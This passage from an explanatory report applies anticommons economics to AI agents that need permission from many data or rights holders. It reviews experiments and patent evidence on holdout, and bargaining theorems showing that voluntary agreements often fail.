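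The students were worse at allowing for risk. When the buyer had a 10 per cent chance of making the profit, each student asked, on average, for about 14 per cent of the full amount. Together, their requests came to seven times the project's expected value. When the chance fell to 1 per cent, the requests came to 57 times the expected value. If owners of patents or data think this way, speculative research will suffer more than safe research, even where the two have the same expected value.

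These are opening requests, and no buyer had the chance to reply. Depoorter and Vanneste treat them as a measure of how far a buyer would have to bargain the owners down, and cite earlier research in which opening prices influenced final ones. The surveys are good evidence that owners ask for more when the buyer needs every part. Because the number of owners was always five, the surveys do not test the prediction that waste grows with the number of owners.

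A related experiment suggests that overuse and underuse are not symmetrical. In *From 'Tragedy' to 'Disaster'*, Parisi, Vanneste and colleagues compared people's choices in equivalent commons and anticommons problems. Participants behaved more opportunistically in the anticommons, and the risk of underuse there was greater than the risk of overuse in the commons. People may find it easier to justify charging a high price for something they own than taking too much of something they share.

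### Bargaining in the laboratory

Real buyers can make counter-offers. Economists have studied this kind of bargaining mostly through land assembly, where a developer needs several neighbouring plots. In an experiment, Collins and Isaac's *Holdout* (2012) found that holdout reliably caused large losses and missed deals. Each group had one buyer and four sellers, who bargained over a computer network for up to twelve minutes and could exchange messages. In some treatments, an accepted offer took effect only if the buyer secured all four units.

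These contingent contracts helped the groups reach agreement but did not make buyers significantly better off, possibly because sellers coordinated more. Collins and Isaac found that sellers discussed a common strategy in their messages more often when contracts were contingent, and most of these messages were about the order in which they would sell and who would go last. They speculate that sellers were more willing to act together because contingent contracts let them split the earnings more equally. Buyers also did worse when information was public, while the content of the messages had little effect on their earnings.

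Buyers can also be at fault. *Who's holding out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2018) reports land-assembly experiments in which groups lost 18.8 per cent of the available gain through delay and failed deals, and much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little. When the buyer had a less valuable substitute plot, the loss fell to 10.1 per cent, delay fell by more than a third, and assembly almost never failed. Even a poor alternative can weaken a veto, so an agent looking for a missing dataset has good reason to check whether a second-best one exists.

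Winn and McCarter also gave some buyers the power of compulsory purchase, which let them take the land at a price set by a legal process. Groups then lost 19.4 per cent, about as much as when each seller had a veto. The parties spent money trying to influence the price, and some owners had to sell land that they valued more than the buyer did. Removing a veto can therefore cause other losses, including when it overrides owners who were right to refuse.

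Most laboratory bargains eventually succeed. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) reviewed earlier experiments and found that assembly failed 9.8 per cent of the time on average, with a range of zero to 59.4 per cent. The average probably understates the difficulty outside the laboratory, because participants in experiments already know who the other parties are, rarely face more than four sellers, and have nothing else to do during the session.

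The same researchers tried taxing owners who hold out. Each group had one buyer and four sellers, and there were thirty negotiations under each set of rules. Under the more successful tax, each owner declared a price, paid tax on it and had to sell if the buyer offered that amount. Overstating the price raised the owner's tax, while understating it risked a sale at a low price. Gains from trade under this tax were 124 per cent higher than in the control groups. That result looks less secure now that *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022) has found that the benefits of taxes on self-declared prices were either statistically insignificant or temporary.

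A newer idea is to reward owners for agreeing even if the project fails. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in which owners who accepted an offer received a bonus if too few others did. Owners may all refuse when each expects the others to refuse, and the bonus gives an owner who expects failure a reason to accept. By the second half of the sessions, owners made 35 per cent more sales with the bonus, and projects reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

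In that game, an owner could earn more by staying out while others sold, so the project apparently did not need every owner. When each holder has a true veto, the project cannot go ahead without them, so nobody can profit by staying out, although they can still demand more for joining. The experiment is therefore better evidence about thresholds, which work more like a voting rule, than about a strict anticommons.

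### Can the holders contract around the problem?

A well-known objection to the theory is that if uncoordinated vetoes waste money, the holders could agree on a joint price and share what they save. It draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument, known as the Coase theorem, that when bargaining costs nothing and people can freely trade their rights, resources reach their best use whoever owned them at the start. For example, two patent owners who charged 1/2 for a joint licence would each earn 0.125 instead of 0.111, and their customers would pay less.

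Buchanan and Yoon accept that such contracts would solve the problem, but assume that something prevents them. They admit that this assumption is harder to defend for an anticommons than for a commons, because there are usually fewer people who can exclude others than people who might use the resource. Twenty owners can meet to negotiate a contract far more easily than thousands of fishermen can.

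Major, King and Marian (2016), in *Anticommons, the Coase Theorem and the Problem of Bundling Inefficiency*, reply that the outcome remains inefficient even with perfect information and free bargaining, because several owners of complementary rights each try to get the most from the buyer and from one another. This shows that separate bargains are not enough, but it doesn't rule out a joint one. A defender of Coase could answer that if bargaining cost nothing, the owners would sign a binding agreement among themselves.

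Getting everyone to sign is itself difficult, as the figures for five holders show. Each holder earns 0.028 when they price separately, and would earn 0.05 if all five agreed on a joint price and split the earnings equally. But if four form a group and the fifth stays out, the market has two sellers, the group and the outsider, and each earns 0.111. The outsider keeps all of that, while the four members divide their share and get 0.028 each, the same as before. The fifth holder therefore has no reason to join for an equal share. The five could still reach a deal by giving the last to join 0.12, which leaves 0.13 for the other four, but each holder would want to be the last to join.

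Schulz and colleagues argue that a single owner can divide a property right without asking anybody, but reuniting the pieces requires agreement among people with reasons to hold out. Property that has been divided too finely therefore tends to stay that way. They suggest that this helps explain old legal rules under which rights lapse after a time limit or a long period without use.

The experiments indicate when private agreements are likely to work. Isaac and Kitchens (2022), in *Experimental Law and Economics*, summarise Javier Portillo's survey of land-assembly studies, which found that contingent contracts, options to buy and competition between sites all reduced holdout. In one of those studies, by Kitchens and Roomets, buyers dealt with four sellers in turn, and everyone could see the values and the prices already agreed. DeSantis and colleagues report that the gains from contingent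 contracts in that study differed from those of compulsory purchase by only 1.5 per cent.

Those conditions fit some of the tasks agents will face. Five firms in a food supply chain deal with one another every week and could sign a single agreement to release their data together. A dozen publishers could do the same for medical reviews, particularly if they expected many requests and did not have to negotiate each one separately. Agreement is less likely when there are many holders, or when they are hard to find or unlikely to deal with one another again.

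A contract also needs holders who are willing and able to accept something in return. Buchanan and Yoon warn that a "genuine zealot" may be indifferent to any compensation, and an honest official cannot take a payment for a permit. If the wildlife agency in Sardinia opposed the resort to protect the animals, a share of the hotel's profits would not have changed its answer.

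## Did overlapping patents really block research and products?

Patents offer a large real-world test of the anticommons theory that separate vetoes cause gridlock, because patent offices record who owns each right and economists can trace later work through papers, new patents and product registrations. The evidence shows that patents have slowed some research and shut out some firms, but disagreement among many owners, the danger the theory stresses, has rarely stopped a project outright.

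### The warning of 1998

In 1998, Heller and the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg warned in the journal *Science* that patents might hold back medical research instead of encouraging it. American universities and companies had begun to patent gene fragments and other research tools that scientists use to discover drugs. A company might need licences from many owners before it could develop a single treatment.

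*Effects of Research Tool Patents and Licensing on Biomedical Innovation* (Walsh, Arora and Cohen, 2003) lists three reasons Heller and Eisenberg gave for expecting negotiations to fail. Many separate deals can cost more than the project is worth. Universities, start-ups and large drug companies have different aims and habits, which makes agreement harder. Nobody knows what an early discovery will be worth, or how broadly a court will read the patent on it, so two parties can value the same licence very differently.

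In *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, Shapiro (2001) saw a similar danger in semiconductors, software and internet commerce. In a patent thicket, a company must license overlapping patents from different owners to make a single product. Price stacking among these owners is called royalty stacking.

Shapiro described another problem, which economists call hold-up. A manufacturer who learns of a patent early can often design around it cheaply. If the patent appears only after production has begun, its owner can threaten to shut the factory and demand far more than the invention would have been worth at the design stage. Shapiro thought companies could deal with royalty stacking by licensing their patents together or swapping licences, but he saw little they could do about hold-up unless the patent system changed.

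The conditions for a patent thicket existed. The number of biotechnology patents issued each year rose from 2,000 in 1985 to more than 13,000 in 2000. But a count of patents on a subject overstates how many could block work on it. Heller and Eisenberg found more than 100 patents that might affect research on the adrenergic receptor, a protein that many drugs act on. Two critics, Seide and MacLeod, found 135 patents that used the term, and concluded after a quick review that a laboratory screening drugs against the receptor would need a few licences at most. Another team, which wanted to put haemoglobin into maize, narrowed 500 patent applications down to 13 relevant patents.

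### What scientists and drug companies reported

Walsh and colleagues interviewed 70 people, mostly lawyers, managers and scientists at ten drug companies, fifteen biotechnology firms and six universities. Of the 55 who discussed whether projects had stopped because several patent owners would not agree, 54 could not point to an example. One company had ended about a quarter of its projects in the previous year because of poor technical prospects or small markets, and none because of trouble licensing research tools.

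The researchers also asked roughly ten people in industry how many licences a typical project needed. The first search might turn up hundreds of patents. Usually none of them needed serious attention, though in a complicated case six to twelve would. Total royalties for research tools were normally 1 to 5 per cent of a drug's sales, which does not suggest severe royalty stacking. The interviewers heard of only one project that was stopped because the combined royalties were too high, and the person who described it blamed a careless manager who had promised percentages without checking earlier agreements.

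Golden Rice, a variety engineered to contain beta-carotene, shows that even a large number of rights need not cause gridlock. It involved as many as 70 pieces of intellectual property and 15 pieces of technical property, spread over 31 institutions. International aid agencies wanted the rice but insisted on clearing the rights first. After about a year of negotiations, Monsanto, Zeneca and others granted free licences for its use in developing countries. The case was unusual because policymakers took an interest and the owners had little income to lose.

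Interviews can miss blocked projects. Walsh and colleagues chose interviewees for their experience rather than at random, and one lawyer told them that projects had been stopped but that client confidentiality prevented sharing details. Projects that never start are even harder to find. One biotechnology lawyer said that a project "never gets off the ground" when the patents look too formidable, while another could remember only one such case among scores of projects.

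Walsh and colleagues argue that if patents often blocked projects, some of the blocked projects would be visible. Scientists at an early stage cannot know every tool they will need or every patent that will be granted, so some would run into a patent thicket halfway through and have to stop. The absence of such half-finished projects suggests that few companies avoid starting for the same reason. This inference is fair for patents that companies could not foresee, but less convincing for companies that stay out of a whole field because they already know it is crowded with patents.

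*View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005), a later survey of a broader group of academic scientists, found that none of the academics in its random sample had abandoned a project because of other people's patents, and about 1 per cent reported a delay of more than a month. Only 5 per cent regularly checked whether anyone had patented the knowledge they were using, so most avoided gridlock without learning whose consent they lacked.

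Heller still defends the original warning with the story of "Compound X", a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The head of research at a large drug company told him that the firm had shelved the compound because it could not pay every owner of a relevant patent and still expect a profit. Each owner thought its own discovery was crucial and charged accordingly. The story fits the theory, but Heller agreed to keep the company and the compound secret, so nobody can check whether the drug was as promising as the informant believed. If the drug worked, even one such loss could matter a great deal, and seventy interviews could easily miss it.

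His other main example is weaker. Bristol-Myers Squibb said it was not working on more than 50 proteins possibly involved in cancer because patent owners refused permission or demanded unreasonable royalties. Walsh and colleagues point out that the complaint appeared in news of a deal between Bristol-Myers and Athersys, a firm that could make proteins without infringing the patents on their genes. Bristol-Myers had found a way around at least some of the refusals. The complaint also does not show that any one project needed consent from several owners, since each protein could have had just one patent owner.

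### Where refusals had more force

Diagnostic testing was the clearest exception to the reassuring interviews. In one survey by Merz, Cho and colleagues, 25 per cent of laboratory physicians reported abandoning a clinical test because of patents. Another survey covered 119 laboratories able to test for haemochromatosis, an inherited disorder that makes the body store too much iron. Twenty-six per cent had not developed the test and 4 per cent had given it up, partly because of a patent licensed exclusively to SmithKline Beecham. The company had sent letters to about half of the laboratories.

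Hospitals charge for tests, which makes their use of a patent easier for the owner to notice and puts them in competition with the owner. Myriad Genetics, which held patents on the breast-cancer gene BRCA1, let researchers run tests but objected when a laboratory gave the results to patients. Critics argued that doctors learn what a gene does partly by testing patients, so restrictions on clinical testing also hold back research.

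Scientists reported more trouble with physical materials, such as cell lines and specially bred mice, than with patents. Walsh and colleagues cite a survey by Campbell and others in which 21 per cent of academic life scientists had abandoned a promising line of research because they could not obtain another scientist's materials or information. Other scientists had granted about 90 per cent of requests, but about half of the respondents had had at least one request refused in three years. The most common reason for refusing was the effort of producing the material, and the least common was commercial concerns.

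The difference makes sense because a scientist can often make a patented tool from its published description and hope that the owner never finds out, but can't experiment on a mouse that another laboratory has declined to send. Most of these refusals, like the one over haemochromatosis, came from a single holder, so they show that one veto can stop research but are little evidence of whether ten vetoes are worse than one.

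### Measuring the effect of a single right

Scientists sometimes publish a discovery in a journal and also patent it. Murray and Stern, in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge*, used 169 such pairs to test whether other scientists drew on a discovery less often once it was patented. They compared citations to each paper before and after the grant, with unpatented papers from the same journals as a control group. After the grant, citations were 9 to 17 per cent lower than expected. The decline grew over the years and was most noticeable for papers by public-sector researchers.

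Murray and Stern call this a modest anticommons effect. The size of the fall in citations is informative, but the comparison can't show that overlapping patents caused it, because a single patent owner could cause the same fall. Some scientists may also have continued the work and left out the citation.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found a larger effect in the race to sequence the human genome. The private firm Celera and the public Human Genome Project were sequencing the same genes. Celera held intellectual property over the genes it sequenced first until the public project resequenced them, up to two years later. Williams compared these genes with others and found that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. The loss persisted after the genes had entered the public domain.

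Gene patents themselves appear to have done less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later scientific papers and commercial work. They found that applicants tended to choose genes that were already attracting more interest, which would bias a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes. To avoid this, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones, and also used differences in how lenient patent examiners were. Both methods indicated that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later innovation.

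The results may differ because Celera and gene patent owners controlled access in different ways. For access to its database, Celera charged companies roughly $5 million to $15 million a year and university laboratories $7,500 to $15,000. It could withhold the data from anyone who did not accept its terms. A gene patent owner, by contrast, had to publish the sequence and then find and sue anyone who used it without permission. No study has tested this explanation on its own, but it fits the different findings for patents and laboratory mice.

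### When courts remove a patent

A patent on an early invention does not always discourage improvements to it. Galasso and Schankerman (2015) show why in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, using a model of two firms that could each develop the same improvement.

Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 to develop and is equally likely to be worth $190,000 or $110,000. Both firms know which value it has, but only one can win the patent. If both invest, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and so expects to lose money. Each firm may therefore hold back in case the other goes ahead. In the model, at least one firm develops the high-value improvement almost every time, but the low-value one only about a third of the time. The overall chance of development is 66 per cent.

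Now suppose that an earlier patent covers the technology. Its owner can license just one of the firms, which removes the fear of duplication, but does not know what the improvement is worth. The firm would accept a fee of $10,000 whether the value is high or low, and a fee of $90,000 only if it is high. The owner demands the higher fee because it brings in $45,000 on average, and the chance of development falls to 50 per cent because the firm refuses when the value is low. An owner who knew the value could set the fee to match, and the improvement would always go ahead, so whether the patent helps or harms depends on whether its owner knows the value.

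To measure the effect, Galasso and Schankerman studied 1,357 rulings on patent validity from 1983 to 2008 by the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals. A computer assigns the judges at random, and the share of votes each judge cast against patents ranged from 24 to 76 per cent. Whether a patent survived therefore depended partly on luck, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of losing a patent from the tendency of valuable technologies to attract both lawsuits and imitators.

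When the court struck down a patent, citations to it in other owners' later patents rose by about 50 per cent on average over the next five years. The increase did not appear in the first two years, which fits firms starting new work better than a burst of publicity. Patents more than fifteen years old, which had little time left to block anyone, showed no effect. The average is imprecise. With expired patents left out, the data are consistent with a rise from about 1 to 125 per cent.

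The effect differed greatly between fields. The researchers estimated that citations rose by 320 per cent in medical instruments and biotechnology, 203 per cent in electronics and 178 per cent in computers and communications. They detected no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. Products in the affected fields combine many patented parts. The increase was also large where patents were scattered among many firms and close to zero where the leading firms held a bigger share of them. The electronics figure is the least reliable, because the effect disappeared when the researchers analysed that field separately.

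These results are the best statistical support for the view that vetoes do more harm when ownership is scattered. They also suggest that the remaining patents in a thicket seldom blocked work completely. If a project needed all ten of its consents, removing one veto would leave nine that could still stop it. Citations rose after a court removed one patent, which implies that users could license, avoid or ignore many of the others.

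The effect came entirely from small firms citing patents that large firms had lost. When a large firm (one with more than 102 patents from the previous five years) lost a patent, citations to it from small firms (those with five or fewer) rose by about 520 per cent, and the number of small firms citing it rose by 285 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect on citations from larger firms, or when the patent had belonged to a small or medium-sized firm. Unlike small firms, large firms that cite a patent usually have patents of their own to offer in exchange or to threaten with.

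These patents were far from typical. Only about 0.05 per cent of American patents reached the appeals court in a validity dispute in the two decades after 1980, and those that did were unusually valuable. Galasso and Schankerman expect the effect to be smaller for ordinary patents. Citations are also an imperfect measure of innovation, although applications to sell medical devices and records of drug trials showed the same contrast between those two fields. The study also cannot show how many inventions would exist if nobody could patent them.

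### From radios to smartphones

Patents have sometimes held up whole industries. The Marconi Company, the inventor Lee De Forest and De Forest's main licensee, AT&T, blocked one another's use of radio technology for about ten years. The deadlock ended in 1919, when the United States Navy pressed for the creation of a new company, RCA. Aircraft makers had a similar deadlock over the Wright brothers' patent and later improvements, until the government arranged for them to license their patents to one another during the First World War.

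Overlapping patents also seemed likely to block semiconductor firms, since, as Shapiro noted, a manufacturer could infringe hundreds of patents with a single product. Chips kept improving anyway, largely because of cross-licences, in which two firms let each other use their patents. In *Don't Fence Me In*, Ziedonis (2004) examined the patents of 67 American semiconductor firms between 1980 and 1994. Firms with large investments in factories patented more heavily when the technology they relied on had many scattered owners. This gave them more patents to trade, and to fight back with if someone threatened to stop production.

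The thicket therefore increased the number of patents without halting the industry. It burdened firms that had to build portfolios for bargaining, and probably burdened newcomers without portfolios the most. Ziedonis studied how existing firms responded, so her results do not show how many newcomers stayed out.

The most heated argument about royalty stacking has been over smartphones, because each phone combines many patented technologies. In *The Smartphone Royalty Stack*, Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett (2014) added up the royalties that patent owners might demand on a $400 phone and got more than $120. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018), in *An Estimate of the Average Cumulative Royalty Yield in the World Mobile Phone Industry*, estimated that the royalties owners had actually collected came to a little over 3 per cent of the value of the phones sold.

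Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. The higher one relies mainly on asking prices, but phone makers bargain, swap licences and refuse to pay. The students in Ghent likewise asked for far more in total than any buyer could have paid. The lower figure leaves out the cost of lawsuits and the value of patents that firms exchange instead of paying cash.

Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015), in *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup*, tested the theory using the prices of products that depend on standard-essential patents, which cover technology that every device must use to meet a shared technical standard. They reasoned that if patent owners were exploiting manufacturers, these prices, adjusted for improvements in quality, should fall more slowly than others. Instead, they fell faster than almost any other prices in the American economy. Progress in these industries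 also did not speed up after 2006, when the Supreme Court made it harder for patent owners to have infringing products taken off the market.

The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that royalties were severely holding back the phone industry. Royalties may still have done harm, because electronics improves quickly for reasons unrelated to patents, and prices might have fallen even faster with lower royalties. Royalty stacking in smartphones seems to have been a real bargaining problem, but the measured harm has been modest.

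### How projects got through

The people Walsh and colleagues interviewed dealt with blocking patents in several ways. They bought a licence if the tool was essential and the price acceptable. Otherwise, they might look for a different method, move the work to a country where the patent did not apply, or challenge the patent in court. Many used the invention and said nothing. A third of the industry respondents, and all nine from universities and government laboratories, admitted occasionally using patented tools without a licence.

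Using patented research tools without a licence was a sensible gamble for a drug company. Most early experiments don't produce a drug, so a firm could try many tools and seek licences only for those that had contributed to a promising one. Patent owners had trouble detecting unlicensed use inside a laboratory, and drug development takes so long that the six-year limit on claims for damages might expire before they found out.

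Patent owners often had good reasons to leave known infringers alone. One respondent said that a lawsuit cost millions of dollars, while the right to work on a particular protein might be worth $100,000. Suing also risked having the patent struck down. A university doing basic research had little money to pay in damages, and it might discover a new use for the invention that the owner could sell. Lawyers in the industry call this restraint "rational forbearance".

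The restraint also depended on relationships. Biotechnology firms wanted to collaborate with university scientists and feared becoming outcasts if they sued one. Miami Children's Hospital, however, demanded $12.50 for each test for Canavan disease, a rare genetic disorder. The manager of a diagnostics firm explained that the hospital, unlike a large research university, did not need to stay on good terms with other institutions. Similarly, DuPont began to press universities over a patented cancer-prone mouse after the company had left molecular biology research.

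None of this gave scientists a legal right to proceed. Many invoked a "research exemption", but American courts had limited it to little more than amusement, idle curiosity and philosophical inquiry. An appeals court confirmed that narrow reading in 2002, in a case against Duke University. The informal practice survived because few patent owners thought their rights worth enforcing.

Being able to invent around a patent helped even people who paid for a licence, because an owner who charges too much will lose the customer to another method. Drug companies also created free alternatives. Bayer, Pfizer, Roche and several others paid $3 million each towards a public collection of human genetic variants, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, added $14 million. Anyone could use those data without asking a private database company for permission.

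Few projects were abandoned, but these workarounds wasted a good deal of time and money. One biotechnology executive said negotiations over licences and related agreements delayed about a third of his firm's projects. A patent lawsuit commonly cost each side between $1 million and $10 million. At one large drug company, checking and negotiating rights took only about a thousandth of the research budget, but the same sum could be a serious burden for a small firm.

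### Which escapes would an AI agent have?

No one has tested these escapes on AI agents, so we can only infer their prospects from the patent record. The main difference is the cost of enforcing a refusal. A patent owner has to notice the infringement, hire lawyers and win a case, while a database owner can require a login and use software to block every request without one. Each further refusal costs no more than the first, so the expense of enforcement no longer forces an owner to tolerate unauthorised use.

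An owner might still allow access for the sake of goodwill. A publisher could let agents working for universities read its articles because it depends on them for authors. But the owner would have to decide to allow this, whereas many patent owners allowed research by not enforcing their patents. As with Comet, some unauthorised use remains possible until sites can reliably tell agents from people.

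An agent's design could remove the leeway that let scientists carry on without permission. A developer may build an agent to check for restrictions and stop whenever it finds one, even one the owner would never have enforced. Most academics in the 2005 survey did not look for patents. An agent that looked every time would find many more missing consents and stop where a scientist would have carried on. This caution may be right, but it means the reassuring patent surveys probably understate how often agents will meet gridlock.

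Celera's database and the withheld laboratory materials are closer comparisons to AI agents' need for permissions than patents are, because the holders controlled access to the data and materials themselves. These restrictions also affected research more than patents did. The comparison is imperfect because scientists often refused to share materials that took work to produce, while a company can copy a dataset almost for free but may refuse for other reasons, such as confidentiality.

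An agent can still look for another route, and this may become easier. A biotechnology lawyer told Walsh and colleagues that sorting through the patents relevant to a project took three or four weeks, followed by three to six months of closer study. An agent could do much of that reading faster and identify which permissions the task needs. In the food-safety example, it might find that the haulier's delivery records contain enough information to replace the wholesaler's. It could not find a substitute when a systematic review must include a particular trial.

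Cross-licensing depends on what the principal owns. A supermarket chain whose agent needs a supplier's records can offer sales data in return, and the supplier may need the chain's cooperation again, but a lone researcher has little to offer. If agents follow the pattern that Galasso and Schankerman found in patents, those working for small principals will have the most trouble getting permission from large rights holders, even when their projects are just as valuable.

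## Can AI agents negotiate their way past many vetoes?

An AI agent can write to a hundred permission holders in the time a person takes to write to one, and negotiate with all of them at once. Capable agents would largely end gridlock if it came only from the time and money needed to find holders and bargain with them. But holders also keep private what they would lose by giving permission and what they intend to do, and faster bargaining does not make them more candid.

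### The case for cheap bargaining

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. Agents might learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep to them, all at very little cost. An agent could request quotes from many suppliers at once and carry on after setbacks that would make a person give up. People might then attempt projects that would not have seemed worth the trouble before.

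In the food-safety example, dealing with each of the five organisations cost $11,000, which used up the whole gain. If an agent did the same work for $500 per organisation, the researcher and the organisations would have $47,500 left to share.

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a developer who wants to put up a building that the neighbours find ugly. The developer's agent would find the price at which every homeowner would agree, and construction would go ahead only if the developer valued the site more than the residents valued the neighbourhood's character. Automated escrow accounts, which hold money until both sides have kept their promises, could replace some lawsuits. Krier recognises that a homeowner might demand an absurd price, and suggests pooling the homeowners' demands and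 taxing inflated ones.

Agents already make small deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, an experiment in which Anthropic let Claude agents trade on behalf of about seventy people for a week in December 2025. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses negotiating agents for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

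These examples support the claim that agents can make small negotiations worthwhile, but they do not test it in an anticommons. A buyer in Project Deal who could not agree with one seller could buy something else, and Walmart rarely depends on one minor supplier. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes the larger prospect as speculation by economists, and notes that researchers have hardly studied language-model agents that negotiate and carry out their own contracts. Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that markets full of agents may still work badly when one party knows something another does not.

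### Why free bargaining can still fail

Suppose a buyer and a seller are bargaining over one dataset. The seller knows what parting with it would cost, the buyer knows what it is worth to her, and neither knows the other's figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether any set of bargaining rules could ensure that the sale happens whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost. They proved that none can if these conditions hold:

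- Each party's figure is private, and neither figure gives any clue to the other.
- The possible figures overlap, so a worthwhile deal may or may not exist.
- Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider puts in money.

Both parties can gain by lying. A seller who overstates its cost may get a higher price, and a buyer who understates its value may pay less. One rule removes this incentive by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither party's own statement then affects the price it faces, so lying gains it nothing. But if the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4 while the seller receives 0.6, and somebody else has to supply the other 0.2.

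Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the case in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average subsidy needed to make every worthwhile trade happen is then 1/6, equal to the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best the parties can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4.

In a simple bargaining game, a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. When both play well, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, even though a sale at 0.5 would have benefited both.

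Under the best rules, the parties trade in 28 per cent of cases, although the buyer's value exceeds the seller's in 50 per cent. They still obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

This result applies even to parties who bargain as well as possible, "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be", and doesn't depend on slow communication or lawyers' fees. Two AI agents that could exchange a million messages a second would face the same limit if their principals' figures stayed private and the other conditions held. The limit is tolerable for a single buyer and seller but becomes severe when a project needs many consents.

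### Five holders and an offer of 0.8

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes would be worth to them. They prove that if these values are independent, under very mild conditions the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of people grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

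Suppose, for example, that an agent needs consent from five holders for a project that everyone knows is worth 4. Consenting costs each holder an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only the holder knows that amount. The five costs add up to 2.5 on average. Their total exceeds 4 in only 1 case in 120, so the project is worth doing in 99.2 per cent of cases.

The agent offers each holder 0.8, which uses up the project's whole value. A holder accepts if her cost is below 0.8, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The chance that all five accept is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The agent cannot improve this chance by offering some holders more and others less, since 0.9 × 0.7 is smaller than 0.8 × 0.8. With ten holders and a project worth 8, the chance that all accept falls to 11 per cent.

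Asking each holder for her cost and paying her that amount, provided that the total is no more than 4, gives her a reason to overstate it. If the other four are honest, a holder whose true cost is 0.3 can claim 1 and the project will still go ahead 96 per cent of the time, leaving her with a profit of 0.7 when it does. Every holder can make the same calculation, but if all five claim 1, the total is 5 and the project fails.

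Cleverer rules would do better than fixed offers, but only up to a point. A holder with a low cost can always pretend to have a higher one, so any rule has to pay her more than her cost to keep her honest. When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, payments must average at least twice the holders' costs. A project worth 4 can therefore go ahead only in a set of cases where the holders' total cost averages 2 or less. The best such set consists of all cases with a total below about 2.53, which is 52 per cent of all cases. The last column of the table gives this ceiling for different numbers of holders.

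| Holders | Value of the project | Worth doing | All accept an offer of 0.8 | Best possible voluntary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 99.2% | 33% | 52% |
| 10 | 8 | over 99.9% | 11% | 33% |
| 20 | 16 | over 99.9% | 1% | 15% |

No voluntary arrangement without a subsidy can do better than the results in the last column, however capable the agents are. With twenty holders, about 85 per cent of projects that are almost certain to be worthwhile fail even under the best rule.

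Fixed prices work much better when only two parties trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a suitable fixed price captures at least half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. By comparison, fixed offers in the example above capture about 44 per cent of the possible gains with five holders and 14 per cent with ten.

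### Changing the conditions

The figures in the table depend on the project being worth less than the agent would have to pay if every holder were as reluctant as possible. If the five-holder project were worth 5, the agent could offer each holder 1 and always succeed. A very valuable project can therefore survive many vetoes, but a project with a moderate margin often fails.

Better information would also help in a way that speed alone would not, and AI agents may have the most to offer here. If an agent could establish from public records that no holder's cost was above 0.8, its offers would always succeed. An agent that has handled thousands of similar requests might estimate holders' costs far more accurately than a researcher making her first request.

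Holders have a good reason not to disclose their costs. A retailer that admits it would share its records for $10,000 should expect an offer only slightly above that. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a commitment problem, because people cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. Confidentiality agreements help somewhat, but they are expensive to draw up and hard to enforce.

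Giving the figures to a neutral computer program instead of the other side would prevent that kind of exploitation. The theorem would still apply, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers rules under which both parties report to a trusted coordinator. A retailer has as much reason to exaggerate its cost to the program as to the buyer. The program would need an independent way to check the figure, such as access to the retailer's accounts.

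In principle, outside money removes the obstacle. The Ford Foundation's grant for *Eyes on the Prize*, for example, paid for rights that the film's own income might not have covered. A public body could subsidise permissions for medical research in the same way, but it too would have to choose which projects to fund without knowing the holders' true costs.

The theorem also has mathematical exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give one in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. Every worthwhile trade then happens at a fixed price of 2, but this result fails if there is even a small chance of a cost or value in between. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that people's wealth does not affect what they will pay for an item, and find that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible. These exceptions concern two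 parties, and they are little help to an agent that needs twenty consents.

### Agents whose instructions do not fit together

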